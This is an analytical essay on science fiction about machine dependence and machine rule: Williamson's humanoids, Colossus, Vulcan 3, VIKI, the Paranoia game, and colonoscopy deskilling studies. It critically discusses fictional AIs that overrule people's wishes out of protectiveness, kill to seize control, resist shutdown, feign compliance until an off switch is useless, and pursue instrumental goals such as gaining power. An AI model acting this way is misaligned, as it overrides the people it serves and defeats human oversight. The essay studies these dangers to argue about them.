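John W. Campbell wrote two stories about dependence on machines. In "Twilight" (1934), machines in the far future keep running perfectly while the people they serve lose all initiative and decline in body and mind. In "The Machine" (1935), a kindly machine foresees the same decline and says goodbye to the human race so that people will stop depending on its generosity.

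Campbell's story contains a good reply to the warning. If care makes people helpless, helplessness is one of the harms a good carer should prevent, which is why parents stop tying their children's shoes. A ruling machine's care makes people helpless only if its directive doesn't list dependence as a harm, or if the machine can't detect dependence developing. Dependence is on the list for Campbell's machine but not for Forster's.

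Campbell's machine tries to cure people's dependence by leaving, but it doesn't ask whether they want it to go, so its last act is as paternalistic as anything it did before. Leaving all at once is also a strange way to treat people who can't feed themselves, when it could have taught them first and withdrawn over fifty years. Campbell doesn't seem to have expected a quick recovery. Telltale Books' *The Machine* lists his two sequels as "The Invaders" and "Rebellion". In the first, aliens easily conquer a humanity that has gone back to a simple life, and people win their freedom only in the second.

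### Williamson's "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in July 1947 in Astounding Science Fiction, which Campbell was then editing. The main character, Underhill, has little success selling household robots in the town of Two Rivers. His own robot clears away dinner before anyone has eaten it. He finds a new shop selling small, graceful black machines called humanoids. They are all parts of one great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, and follow a single directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

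The humanoids take over the town by offering to run each household in exchange for its property. They give free trials and deposit enough money at the bank to cover any debts. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his humanoid "says I don't have to work, any more". The bank refuses Underhill another loan. When he says that he would rather take care of himself, a humanoid answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

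The directive requires the humanoids to obey, yet they ignore almost everything Underhill tells them. They put guarding people above obeying them, and the bans follow from that ranking and a few further assumptions.

One assumption is that any risk, however small, counts as harm. Another, which is true in the story, is that a humanoid can do nearly everything more safely than a person can. Driving is therefore "much too dangerous for human beings", and every car will have a humanoid driver. The humanoids also take over cooking, because stoves burn and knives cut, and sewing, because needles are sharp. Underhill likes working with his hands, and early in the story he whistles while he mends a screen door, but tools are dangerous too. Nobody needs to run a business when the humanoids supply everything, and Underhill's debts show how miserable a business can make its owner. The humanoids expect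 to do without police once they supervise everyone.

The humanoids also count unhappiness as harm. They take away the novels of Underhill's wife, Aurora, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. They apply the same reasoning to anyone who is unhappy about the humanoids. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes them operating on such people's brains to remove the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled. A humanoid has already assured Underhill that they can't injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to someone else, so they presumably classify the surgery as medicine.

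Troynovant compares the directive with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A robot must obey orders unless they conflict with that duty. Williamson's directive mentions obedience first, but his humanoids also put protection above obedience, even when the danger is as ordinary as a bread knife. They therefore refuse any order that would let a person take a risk.

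Aurora's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids after a war, so that people could never destroy themselves in another. He and Underhill build a device to switch off the directive from a distance, but it fails. Sledge is dangerously ill by then and has to accept the humanoids' medical help. When Underhill visits him in hospital, Sledge is much healthier, and the humanoids say a brain tumour had made him think he was their creator, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*. Underhill hurriedly says he is perfectly happy. He is last seen with his hands folded on his knees and nothing left to do.

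A post by Galaxy Press includes two explanations of the story from Williamson. The first is that inventions made with good intentions can have disastrous results, which was on many people's minds two years after Hiroshima. Much later, he saw that the feeling in the story came from his childhood, when people who loved him had protected him too much. The second explanation fits the humanoids better than the first. They are never angry and never lie about what they intend, and Underhill can't find anyone to hate.

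Williamson continued the idea in a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), set some ninety years later on another planet. Kirkus Reviews says the directive in effect bans anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", and finds the novel more hopeful than the original story. But the novel's hero accepts the humanoids only after treatment that changes his mind, so readers may doubt how hopeful it is.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

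All three writers warn against dependence on a machine, but they support different claims about what it does.

| Claim | Forster | Campbell | Williamson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills fade | Yes: nobody understands the whole Machine | Yes: people have come to rely on the machine for everything | Hardly: the humanoids forbid skills that people still have |
| People stop wanting freedom | Yes, apart from Kuno and a few others | Partly: "Twilight" makes the case more fully | Partly: some people are glad to give up, and the rest need surgery |
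| A society that can't repair its machine dies with it | Yes | No: people survive the loss, though with great difficulty | No: the machine never breaks |

Williamson's story is mainly about prohibition, though it is often read as a warning about softness. When the humanoids stop him, Underhill can still drive, mend a door and run a business, though he runs it badly. A century under the ban would surely erase those skills, but lifting it early enough would prevent that.

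He also provides some evidence against the claim that comfort destroys the wish for freedom. If it did, the humanoids could wait and wouldn't need to operate on anyone. The best support for the claim in his story is a small scene in which Underhill's daughter, Gay, gives up the violin. Nobody has forbidden it, but the humanoids play so well that she sees no point in trying.

The death of a whole society is the easiest of these dangers to prevent, though it makes the best ending. It can happen only if the society depends on a single machine that has no substitute and that nobody can repair. A sensible government would keep a second system, train people to repair both, and occasionally switch off the main one to test these arrangements. Walter M. Miller drew a similar moral in "Dumb Waiter", where, according to the Aberystwyth University essay, the fault lies in people's failure to understand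 and control their tools.

Losing the wish for freedom is worse, because people who don't want to take over from the machine won't bother with the spare system or the training. George Orwell had this in mind when he wrote that the machine, like a drug, is "useful, dangerous, and habit-forming". This loss is also the hardest of the three to recognise, because an outsider can't easily tell whether someone has lost the capacity to want a thing or just doesn't want it. Vashti doesn't want to visit the surface, but most people who live in pleasant flats don't want to sleep in the woods either.

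### Have people heard this before?

Writers have long predicted that new tools would ruin people. Asimov liked the story of a Spartan king who saw a catapult in use and mourned the end of human valour. Plato's Socrates worries that writing will weaken memory. It probably did, at least for long poems, but readers gained far more than they lost. Most people today can't make a fire without matches or navigate by the stars, but they aren't considered helpless.

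This is a good answer to alarm about any one skill. It works because giving up the old skill made room for new ones, and because someone still knew how to make the tool. A ruling machine might remove both conditions. If it can do the new work as well as the old, people who hand over a skill don't gain another. And in Forster's underground city, the people who understood the machine have died, so no one can repair it when it fails.

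Another reply is that people freed from work don't have to decline. William Morris imagined this in *News from Nowhere* (1890), his answer to Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a popular novel about a utopia organised like one giant factory. Morris's people use greatly improved machines for tedious work and do without machines for work they enjoy. Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society whose machines could do all the work, give a similar answer at greater length.

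Chess is evidence for Morris's view. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet millions of people still play, study and improve. They evidently don't feel about chess as Gay does about the violin. The humanoids would never have let Morris's people use a chisel, so Morris and Williamson could agree that the trouble starts when machines stop people from choosing which work to keep.

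Hobbies are unlikely to preserve the skills of governing. People bake bread and play chess for fun, but hardly anyone negotiates a budget or settles a water dispute for fun, and it wouldn't be the same skill if nothing depended on the result. Morris shows how crafts could survive alongside excellent machines, but not how political judgement would survive if a machine made all the decisions.

### Evidence from doctors who use AI

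The claim that skills fade is the only one of the three that researchers have tested much with current AI. The best-known tests come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

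Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Whether the AI was on depended on the date of the examination, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

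The fall was large and quick, but the study wasn't an experiment, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before the AI was introduced, though chance could explain that gap. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

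Even if AI did cause the fall, "loss of skill" may be the wrong name for it. It would be odd for someone to forget in three months what they had practised for nearly thirty years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work alone. That is closer to a loss of will than of ability, and it should be easier to reverse.

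A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to this idea. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that is quicker to record than adenoma detection but less well tested.

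| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. A modest loss is still possible, because the trial had no comparison group and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

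Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured doctors after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The loss might therefore last only as long as the AI is around. A Japanese study makes this explanation less likely. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms for three years and compared 4,712 colonoscopies from matched patients. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. But three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss, so this study doesn't settle the matter either.

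The Polish result is worth taking seriously, but nobody has yet confirmed it, and the two studies that could have confirmed it found no decline. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) rates the evidence for lost skill as only an early signal. Sánchez, the sole author, chose the studies by hand, so the review is more a useful opinion than a complete survey of the evidence.

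This research provides little evidence about the societies Forster and Williamson imagined. It covers one task that depends on visual skill, and most of the doctors had learned to do it without AI. A six-point fall in detection could lead to deaths, but the doctors could still examine patients when the AI was off. They had not handed over decisions about what medicine is for, and the studies did not measure whether they still wanted to decide things for themselves.

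Forster worried most about people who had never learned the skill, and the evidence about them is thin but rather encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained without it. Those who had trained with AI did better in their later, independent work. The study included only six doctors, all of whom had human teachers who knew how to do the job.

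## The warning that a machine built to protect will rule by force

The humanoids of Wing IV do housework and keep their owners alive and well fed. D. F. Jones, a British novelist who had commanded ships in the Second World War, gave a protective machine control of nuclear missiles in his novel *Colossus* (1966). Joseph Sargent directed the film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970).

The warning is that a machine with a protective goal and the means to enforce it will treat human consent as an obstacle. People who are free to refuse protection may do so, and the machine will then have failed to protect them. A machine that can only advise has to accept their refusal, but an armed one can override it. If its directive doesn't mention consent, even a machine that works correctly and feels no anger has a reason to use force and no reason to hold back.

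### Why nobody can switch Colossus off

In the novel, the United States of North America spends ten years building Colossus to run its nuclear defence. Charles Forbin, who leads the project, has misgivings. When a colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, Forbin replies that everyone else should have to read it, as Paul Dellinger recounts in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (2019). The President has no such doubts and is glad to be rid of the responsibility.

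His reasons have some merit. Colossus can absorb more intelligence reports than any human staff, and it never panics. In the film he tells the world that Colossus "cannot act in a sudden fit of temper". The novel adds an economic reason, which Mark Yon describes in SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*: a country with such a defence could spend less on its army and more on its people's welfare.

The builders put Colossus inside a mountain with its own reactor and a moat of radiation, and Forbin is the last person to leave. Once it is running, "no human being can touch Colossus" (quoted from the novel in Kirkus Reviews, 1967). David Pynadath, in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), explains this by comparing Colossus with HAL, which came from a space programme and had higher functions that an astronaut could shut down. Colossus came from a military programme that worried more about the Soviets than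 about the computer, and a Soviet agent might reach any switch that Forbin could.

Deterrence is a second reason for putting the machine out of everyone's reach. An enemy may gamble that the President will lose his nerve and call off a counterattack, but the gamble is pointless if nobody can call it off. Yon finds the novel's excuse for leaving out safeguards plausible but not great. That seems about right, because deterrence is a good reason to restrict access to the machine but a poor reason to rule it out entirely.

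The President also guarantees that Colossus "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat," but Colossus decides what counts as a threat.

### From the first message to the closing speech

Minutes after the film's Colossus starts work, it reports that another system exists. This is Guardian, a Soviet defence computer that the CIA had failed to identify. Colossus asks for a link to it, and both governments agree. The President hopes to find out what Guardian can do. The machines start with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour, and then continue in a language no human can follow. The leaders cut the link because they fear the machines are trading military secrets.

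The machines demand their connection back. When the leaders refuse, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The Americans restore their side in time, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets say they are trying to reconnect but are too slow, and the American missile destroys a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town. The Soviet government tells its people that a meteorite caused the destruction.

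Forbin then flies to Rome to meet Kuprin, Guardian's designer, while they can still talk in private. The machines find out, and Soviet agents kill Kuprin on their orders. Colossus puts Forbin under house arrest and has people install cameras to watch him. Forbin tells it that he needs private nights with a mistress, and his colleague Cleo Markham poses as the mistress so that she can carry messages. When Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires a woman, he says every night, and it replies that it asked what he requires, not what he wants.

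The resistance tries two plans. In the first, programmers feed Colossus a doctored test program to overload it, and Colossus has them executed and their bodies left where they fell for a day. In the second, technicians fit the missiles with fake triggers during servicing. At this stage Colossus can launch missiles but can't aim them, according to *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an essay on the design site Sci-fi Interfaces. It therefore orders both governments to point their missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, which gives the technicians access to the weapons much sooner than they expected. Colossus lets them continue, then blows up a missile site in both governments' territory during a broadcast to the whole world.

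By now Colossus has merged with Guardian and calls itself the voice of World Control. The site's plot summary, *Overview — Colossus* (2019), transcribes the speech. Colossus offers people "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It admits to killing thousands "to establish control and to prevent the death of millions later on". It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease. It says that freedom is an illusion, and that a machine's rule hurts human pride less than the rule of other people. It predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and Forbin answers, "Never."

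Jones's novel follows the same course, with some differences that matter:

| Event | Novel | Film |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles | Both governments give in; the machines destroy the missiles in flight, but the explosions kill thousands | One missile gets through and destroys the oil complex and the town |
| Death of Guardian's designer | Soviet agents behead him | Soviet agents kill him in Rome |
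| Punishment for tampering with missiles | Colossus sets off a warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles | Colossus blows up one site in each country |
| Home of the next computer | The Isle of Wight, after its residents leave | Crete, with 500,000 people to move |
| Forbin's answer | "Never!", and then "Never?" | "Never" |

The destruction of Los Angeles makes the novel's point more sharply than anything in the film, because a machine that Americans built to protect their cities from Soviet missiles uses a Soviet missile to destroy one. The novel's final question mark is also better than the film's defiant ending, because it leaves open whether Colossus is right about what people will accept.

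### What the sequels do to the verdict

In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, many people have accepted Colossus's rule, and a religion called the Sect worships the machine. The description from the book's publisher, Hachette, mentions constant surveillance and a ban on art. Colossus experiments on people to learn about emotion. In one test, an artist dies trying to save the *Mona Lisa*.

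Cleo, now married to Forbin, secretly leads a group that wants to overthrow the machine. Forbin joins the plot after Colossus imprisons her, and the rebels wipe Colossus's memory by following instructions radioed from Mars. They learn only afterward that Colossus had foreseen an attack from Mars and was preparing for it. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians arrive and demand half the world's oxygen, which would kill a quarter of the population. Forbin's colleague Blake gets Colossus working again, and at the end of the trilogy it serves as humanity's guardian until people can learn to guard themselves.

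The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Jones, D F* criticises the sequels for diluting the first book's warning. The sequels nearly reverse that warning, because the rebels who remove Colossus leave the Earth defenceless against the Martians.

This is weak evidence for machine rule, partly because Jones had to bring in Martians to supply it. Colossus also evidently hadn't told even Forbin, its own spokesman, about the danger from Mars. If it had, he might not have taken the Martians' advice. When the rebels restore Colossus, it decides to let the Martians take the oxygen, because the Sun will one day swallow the Earth and people will need Mars as a refuge. Forbin disobeys and dies destroying the machine that collects the oxygen. Colossus and the Martians then agree on a slower method that leaves human life undisturbed. This much better option was available all along, but Colossus reached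 it only after Forbin disobeyed.

### Colossus's arithmetic

Colossus justifies itself by arguing that a small number of deaths now will prevent far more later, if they frighten everyone into obedience. War kills enormous numbers of people, it reasons, and people have shown that they won't stop fighting.

Invented figures show how strong this looks. Suppose that:

- Colossus kills 5,000 people while taking control;
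- without Colossus, the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year;
- such a war would kill 50 million people.

The expected number of deaths from war is then 1% of 50 million, or 500,000 a year. By preventing war, Colossus offsets its 5,000 killings in under four days. Offsetting 300,000 would take about seven months. The higher figure matters because *Overview — Colossus* puts the dead from the Siberian missile alone at hundreds of thousands, far more than the "thousands" in the speech.

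*Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* makes a similar calculation with historical figures. It estimates that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people, so a machine that thinks in numbers would consider a million deaths well worth accepting to prevent another billion.

The result depends almost entirely on the yearly chance of nuclear war, which nobody knows. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the expected deaths fall to 50 a year, and Colossus needs a century to make up for the first 5,000 people it kills. The world has gone 56 years since the film without a nuclear war. The chance of that was about 57% if the yearly risk was 1%, and nearly 100% if it was one in a million. Both figures are consistent with the record, so it doesn't show whether Colossus would save more people than it killed early on or only after a century.

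The same essay points out that people also reduced the risk of nuclear war without a machine's help, through argument, diplomacy and the judgement of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. He could act on that judgement because the Soviet system still relied on a person to assess the warning.

The sum also treats Colossus as perfectly safe. A fairer version would be:

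lives saved per year = (*p* − *q*) × *W* − *d*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of war without the machine, *q* is the yearly chance that the machine makes an equally deadly mistake, *W* is the number of people either disaster would kill, and *d* is the number the machine kills each year to keep order. Colossus sets *q* at zero, but it is not obvious that *q* would be zero when one computer controls every missile and nobody can stop it. If *q* is as large as *p*, machine rule saves nobody and still kills *d* people a year.

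Better estimates wouldn't remove the objection to coercion. Colossus killed the Siberian oil workers to make other people obey, and the workers had no say in whether the link was cut. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* calls Colossus a brutal dictator but also offers a defence. People grab a toddler running towards a busy road, and they intervene when someone is too ill or drunk to judge a danger. Perhaps humanity with nuclear weapons is like the toddler. But the comparison doesn't justify killing the oil workers, because grabbing the toddler protects the toddler.

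Colossus would have a stronger argument if it compared itself to the police. War harms other people, so preventing it isn't merely paternalism, and most people accept that a state may use force to stop killings. But a police chief who destroyed a town because its mayor was slow to respond would go to prison.

Colossus estimates the danger, chooses the remedy, carries it out and then announces that "This object is attained," and nobody can send it to prison. A defender has to presume that it sees further than people do, tests its plans better and has no selfish motive. The film gives very little evidence for any of this. Colossus switches to a backup when a satellite loses power, learns calculus and makes discoveries in physics. These are good reasons to trust it about physics, but not to trust it to govern. Its success in taking over proves even less, because that depended mostly on its control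 of the missiles. Pynadath remarks that the single rule "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X" would have worked as well.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* interprets the film as saying that people should keep their autonomy even at the risk of a third world war. That is hard to defend if the risk is anything like 1% a year, because people killed in the war would lose their autonomy too. A more persuasive objection to the computer's rule is that only the computer can calculate the risk, so people can't check the result it uses to justify taking power.

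### Vulcan 3 and VIKI

In Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), officials have some control over the machine because they choose what it knows. After a third world war, an organisation called Unity governs the Earth with the help of a computer, Vulcan 3. A movement called the Healers wants to overthrow Unity. Jason Dill, Unity's managing director, withholds all information about the Healers from Vulcan 3 on the advice of the older Vulcan 2, which warns him that its successor would order mass executions.

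Ascher argued that whoever chooses the facts has already done much of the deciding, and Dill relies on this when he withholds data from Vulcan 3. The plan fails because Vulcan 3 notices that data is missing. It correctly concludes that someone is hiding an enemy from it and secretly builds machines that kill. Dill faces a charge of treason for withholding the data and dies when the meeting turns into a fight. Some of the directors join the Healers and destroy the computer.

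Dill's secrecy was a bad substitute for an override. It left Vulcan 3 with all its power, a false picture of the world, and a good reason to distrust the people around it. If Dill believed that Vulcan 3 would massacre the Healers, he should have tried to remove it from government. His adviser, Vulcan 2, wasn't neutral, because it feared being replaced and had founded the Healers itself.

Vulcan 3 fights to protect itself, whereas Colossus claims to be protecting everyone. These motives overlap, because a machine directed to protect people can't prevent a war if it is destroyed, so it also has a reason to protect itself.

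VIKI, in the film *I, Robot* (2004), starts from a directive that looks much safer. It is the central computer of the company that makes the world's household robots, and all of them follow Asimov's Three Laws. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, describes the film's hero as fighting a robot rebellion. In fact the robots are obeying VIKI, and VIKI thinks it is obeying the First Law, with its ban on harm through inaction. VIKI reasons like this:

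1. People wage wars and poison their own planet.
2. The First Law must therefore protect humanity as a whole, as well as each person.
3. Standing by while humanity harms itself would be inaction.
4. So the robots must take control, even if some people die and the rest lose some of their freedom.

The robots order people indoors and attack those who resist. VIKI gets from a rule against harm to a reason for a coup in two steps. The first replaces the individual human being with humanity, which lets VIKI sacrifice one person to save others. Asimov's own Machines take the same step, much more quietly. The second relies on the rule's clause about inaction, which turns a ban on harm into a duty to step in. A plain ban on harming anyone would have stopped VIKI, but it would also stop a robot from knocking down a gunman to save a crowd.

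VIKI is therefore more worrying than Colossus in one respect. A viewer can blame careless designers for Colossus, since nobody seems to have given it any rule against killing, but VIKI's designers thought of that rule and put it first.

### How a goal goes too far

The makers of Colossus and VIKI gave them a short goal and left out everything that seemed too obvious to mention, such as that the people being protected should still be in charge afterwards. The machines take control in pursuit of that goal, not out of hatred. A person would fill in what was left out, but a machine that acts only on the goal has no reason to, and the better it is at reaching the goal, the more of these unstated conditions it will violate.

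The President describes Colossus as a machine that watches for an attack on America and its allies and responds to it. In the closing speech, Colossus says that it was built "to prevent war", and nobody in the film remarks on the change. Responding to attacks is a limited job that requires no action on most days, but preventing war never ends, because anyone who could start one remains a risk, including the American government.

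Some steps also help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation, learning more, getting better equipment and controlling more resources. Systems with very different goals therefore have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* identifies several of these steps in the film, where Colossus improves its reasoning and hardware, seeks control of weapons and kills people to control the rest. None of this requires a separate desire for power. The essay also questions why Forbin, who designed Colossus, was so surprised.

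Colossus probably understands what Forbin really wanted, since in its speech it anticipates the complaint about lost freedom and answers it before anyone can speak. But understanding what people want doesn't give it a reason to provide it. In this, Colossus is closer to Wiener's djinnee than to his monkey's paw, which granted a wish too literally.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction offers another explanation, that Colossus "develops ambitions of its own". The promises about famine and disease give this some support, since nobody had asked a missile computer to deal with either. If so, wording its goal better wouldn't have saved anyone, because the machine would have outgrown any goal its makers gave it. The film doesn't settle the question, but on either reading the makers needed a way to stop the machine.

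### Would an off switch have been enough?

Perhaps these stories are not an argument against machine judgement. Colossus was right about Guardian when the CIA was not, and it might have been an excellent adviser. People died because their leaders had given it the missiles and removed the override. *Colossus*, a critical essay on a University of Southern California site, says the whole plot depends on viewers accepting this irrevocable transfer of control. It calls the film's warning too obvious and implausible to have much effect. It also notes that Forbin and his colleagues largely escape blame, though they designed the computer.

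Much of this reply is right. If officers had kept control of the launches, the President could have refused Colossus's demand for a link, and the oil workers would have survived. It is also right that the people who sealed the mountain are responsible.

Adding an override would not fully solve the problem, though. The President left one out because an enemy could threaten, bribe or deceive whoever controlled it. Requiring several people to agree would make this harder, but it would also make the override slower to use, and Colossus needed only minutes to act.

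The machine may also resist being shut down. HAL killed the rest of the crew before the surviving astronaut could shut it down. A machine that expects people to interfere with its goal has a reason to disable the off switch, or to behave well until the switch can no longer stop it. Colossus similarly let the technicians believe they were disarming its missiles.

The leaders in the film had one override left, which was to cut the cable between Colossus and Guardian. When they cut it, Colossus launched a missile in response.

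## Paranoia and the warning that people and errors hide behind the machine

Colossus takes power from the people who built it. In other stories, the builders keep their power or leave their mistakes in the machine, while everyone else believes the machine is in charge. The warning in these stories is that machine rule is ordinary misrule, made easier to excuse because people can blame the machine.

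A machine works from facts, rules and priorities that people have given it. If one of these is wrong, it repeats the mistake in every case it handles, without the doubts that might lead a clerk to ask a colleague. This can happen without anyone intending harm. But anyone who can change the machine can also hide behind it, because people who hate its decisions may think that nobody made them and so not blame anyone, as they would blame a minister.

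An override is less reassuring in these stories than it would have been in *Colossus*, because a few people usually have one and use it for their own benefit.

### A city that trusts a file from 1957

West End Games published the role-playing game *Paranoia* in 1984. Greg Costikyan and Eric Goldberg had developed it from a game that Dan Gelber ran for his friends. Each player plays one character, while a gamemaster describes the world, plays everyone else and decides what happens.

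The characters live in Alpha Complex, an underground city where the Computer looks after the last of humanity. The Computer insists that it is everyone's friend, so players call it Friend Computer. Every citizen has a security clearance named after a colour, as Reviews from R'lyeh's *1984* (2024) explains. Most people are infrared, the lowest clearance, and the higher ones are red, orange, yellow, green, blue, indigo, violet and ultraviolet, in ascending order. Clearance determines which corridors people may use, what they may own and what they may know. Citizens also come in sets of six identical clones, and when one dies, the next takes over his duties.

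The players are Troubleshooters, whom the Computer has promoted to red to find and shoot traitors. The Computer wants its citizens to be happy, and the promotional text on Noble Knight Games' *Paranoia (1st Edition)* reads, "If you are not happy, you may be used as reactor shielding."

People with ultraviolet clearance, called High Programmers, are allowed to change the Computer's code. They have long been adding their own programs, which often contradict each other, according to io9's *Why the Paranoia RPG's Alpha Complex is the greatest dystopia of all*. Nobody can work out how long this has gone on because the Computer has declared every year to be 214. These changes may have driven the Computer mad, though the original rulebook gives another explanation.

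Grasso and MacDougall (2018) retell the backstory of *Paranoia* in *Gaming the Post-Apocalypse*. A third world war is over by 1992. After a few decades of peace, "a planetoid the size of Sheboygan", a small city in Wisconsin, hits the Earth. The impact sets off a forgotten Soviet missile, which sets off North America's automatic defences. A supercomputer under Des Moines, Iowa, searches its memory for an explanation. It concludes from a 1957 file that Communists are attacking America, and it never recovers.

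MacDougall had remembered a simpler version, in which the computer mistakes the planetoid for a missile, and finds it more elegant. But the published version makes a better point about machines. The Soviet missile was real, so the computer matched the evidence to the file correctly. It went wrong because nobody had fired the missile, and a file from 1957 didn't allow for that possibility. Somebody had written the file for a reason, but like the order in Miller's "Dumb Waiter", it stayed in use after the conditions it was written for had ended.

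The Computer also doesn't know what a Communist is. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Paranoia* points out that the Computer hunts Communists while running the ultimate totalitarian communist society. The Communists who do live there are no great threat. Wyrd Science's *The Cassandra Complex* compares them to cargo cultists because they put on thick Russian accents and worship Soviet fur hats.

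### How the rules make the argument

Every Troubleshooter is secretly a mutant and a member of a banned society, and the penalty for either is death. The Computer is right to believe that traitors surround it, but only because it has defined treason so broadly that everyone is guilty. Its agents can always find a real traitor, and each one they find makes the hunt seem necessary.

The scoring rules also encourage characters to turn on one another. In the 1984 edition, according to Reviews from R'lyeh, characters earn commendation points for completing missions and eliminating traitors. They earn treason points for failing an order, doubting the Computer, or being a mutant or secret society member, as all of them secretly are. Failing to report treason is also treason. If a character's treason points exceed his commendation points by ten or more, the Computer orders his death. Someone with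 twelve treason points and three commendation points is one point from execution, and the quickest way to safety is to catch another traitor.

Knowing the rules is also treason for anyone without ultraviolet clearance, so the players' booklet doesn't explain them. A player who objects that the gamemaster has misread a rule reveals that he has read it. The ban covers ordinary knowledge too. In one of the book's examples, the Troubleshooters go outdoors and meet a small fluffy animal. One of them calls it a squirrel, and the Computer will want to know where he learned the word.

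A secret rule is much more useful to an official than a harsh rule that everyone knows. People can plan around a known rule and complain when an official breaks it. In Alpha Complex the rules are secret, so people can do neither, and those with high clearance can do as they like and claim they are following policy.

Paranoia illustrates the warning most neatly in how people play it, rather than in its story, because a human gamemaster speaks for the Computer at every table and holds temporary ultraviolet clearance. According to Reviews from R'lyeh, the gamemaster's booklet advises sounding impartial, whether or not one is, and letting players blame their deaths on bad luck or their own stupidity, tactics that a High Programmer could also use.

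### Why everyone informs on everyone else

Suppose two Troubleshooters, Ada and Ben, each discover that the other is a mutant. Each has to decide, without consulting the other, whether to tell the Computer. In the invented scores below, 3 means a promotion, 2 means getting home safely, 1 means a painful interrogation and 0 means execution.

| | Ben keeps quiet | Ben denounces Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps quiet | Ada 2, Ben 2 | Ada 0, Ben 3 |
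| Ada denounces Ben | Ada 3, Ben 0 | Ada 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben keeps quiet, Ada gets 3 by denouncing him and 2 by keeping quiet. If Ben denounces her, she gets 1 by denouncing him too and 0 by keeping quiet. So she should denounce him whatever he does, and he should do the same to her. They each end up with 1, when both could have had 2 by keeping quiet. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

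Actual play is harsher than the table because it matters who speaks first. Nicoll (2017), in *Don't Worry, Be Happy*, says that players stay safe by tattling first, and io9 adds that dead clones can't contradict your story. If Ada expects Ben to report her, her best move is to shoot him before he can and then give her own account.

People who expect to meet again can sometimes escape this trap. Let *w* be the chance, after each mission, that Ada and Ben will work together on another, and suppose that one betrayal would end all trust between them. If they both keep quiet every time, each can expect a total of 2/(1 − *w*). If Ada betrays Ben now, she gets 3 for this mission and 1 for each later one, for an expected total of 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping quiet gives her at least as high a total when *w* is one half or more. Few Troubleshooters could count on odds that good. According to The Escapist's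 *Player-Prompted Paranoia*, they lived for hours, if not minutes, in the early days.

This outcome depends mostly on the reward for informing. Ada and Ben don't have to be wicked, and the machine doesn't have to be clever. If denouncing a silent colleague earned 1 instead of 3, Ada would do better to keep quiet as long as she expected Ben to do the same. Whoever set the reward caused most of the betrayals, but the only person Ada sees in the briefing room is Ben, who really is a traitor.

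### "Robot Imana-665-C"

*Paranoia Flashbacks* (Rolston, Smith and colleagues, 2005) reprints a short mission from 1985 that shows how little the Computer may have to do with a disaster. An accident in a research department has killed most of the staff and destroyed the records. George-B-MEM-4, who was the acting undersecretary to the temporary assistant director, is now in charge, and the Computer still expects normal production. A High Programmer named Alon-U also keeps asking when he will get his robot back from repair. George doesn't know what the robot is or what is wrong with it, and he is afraid to admit it.

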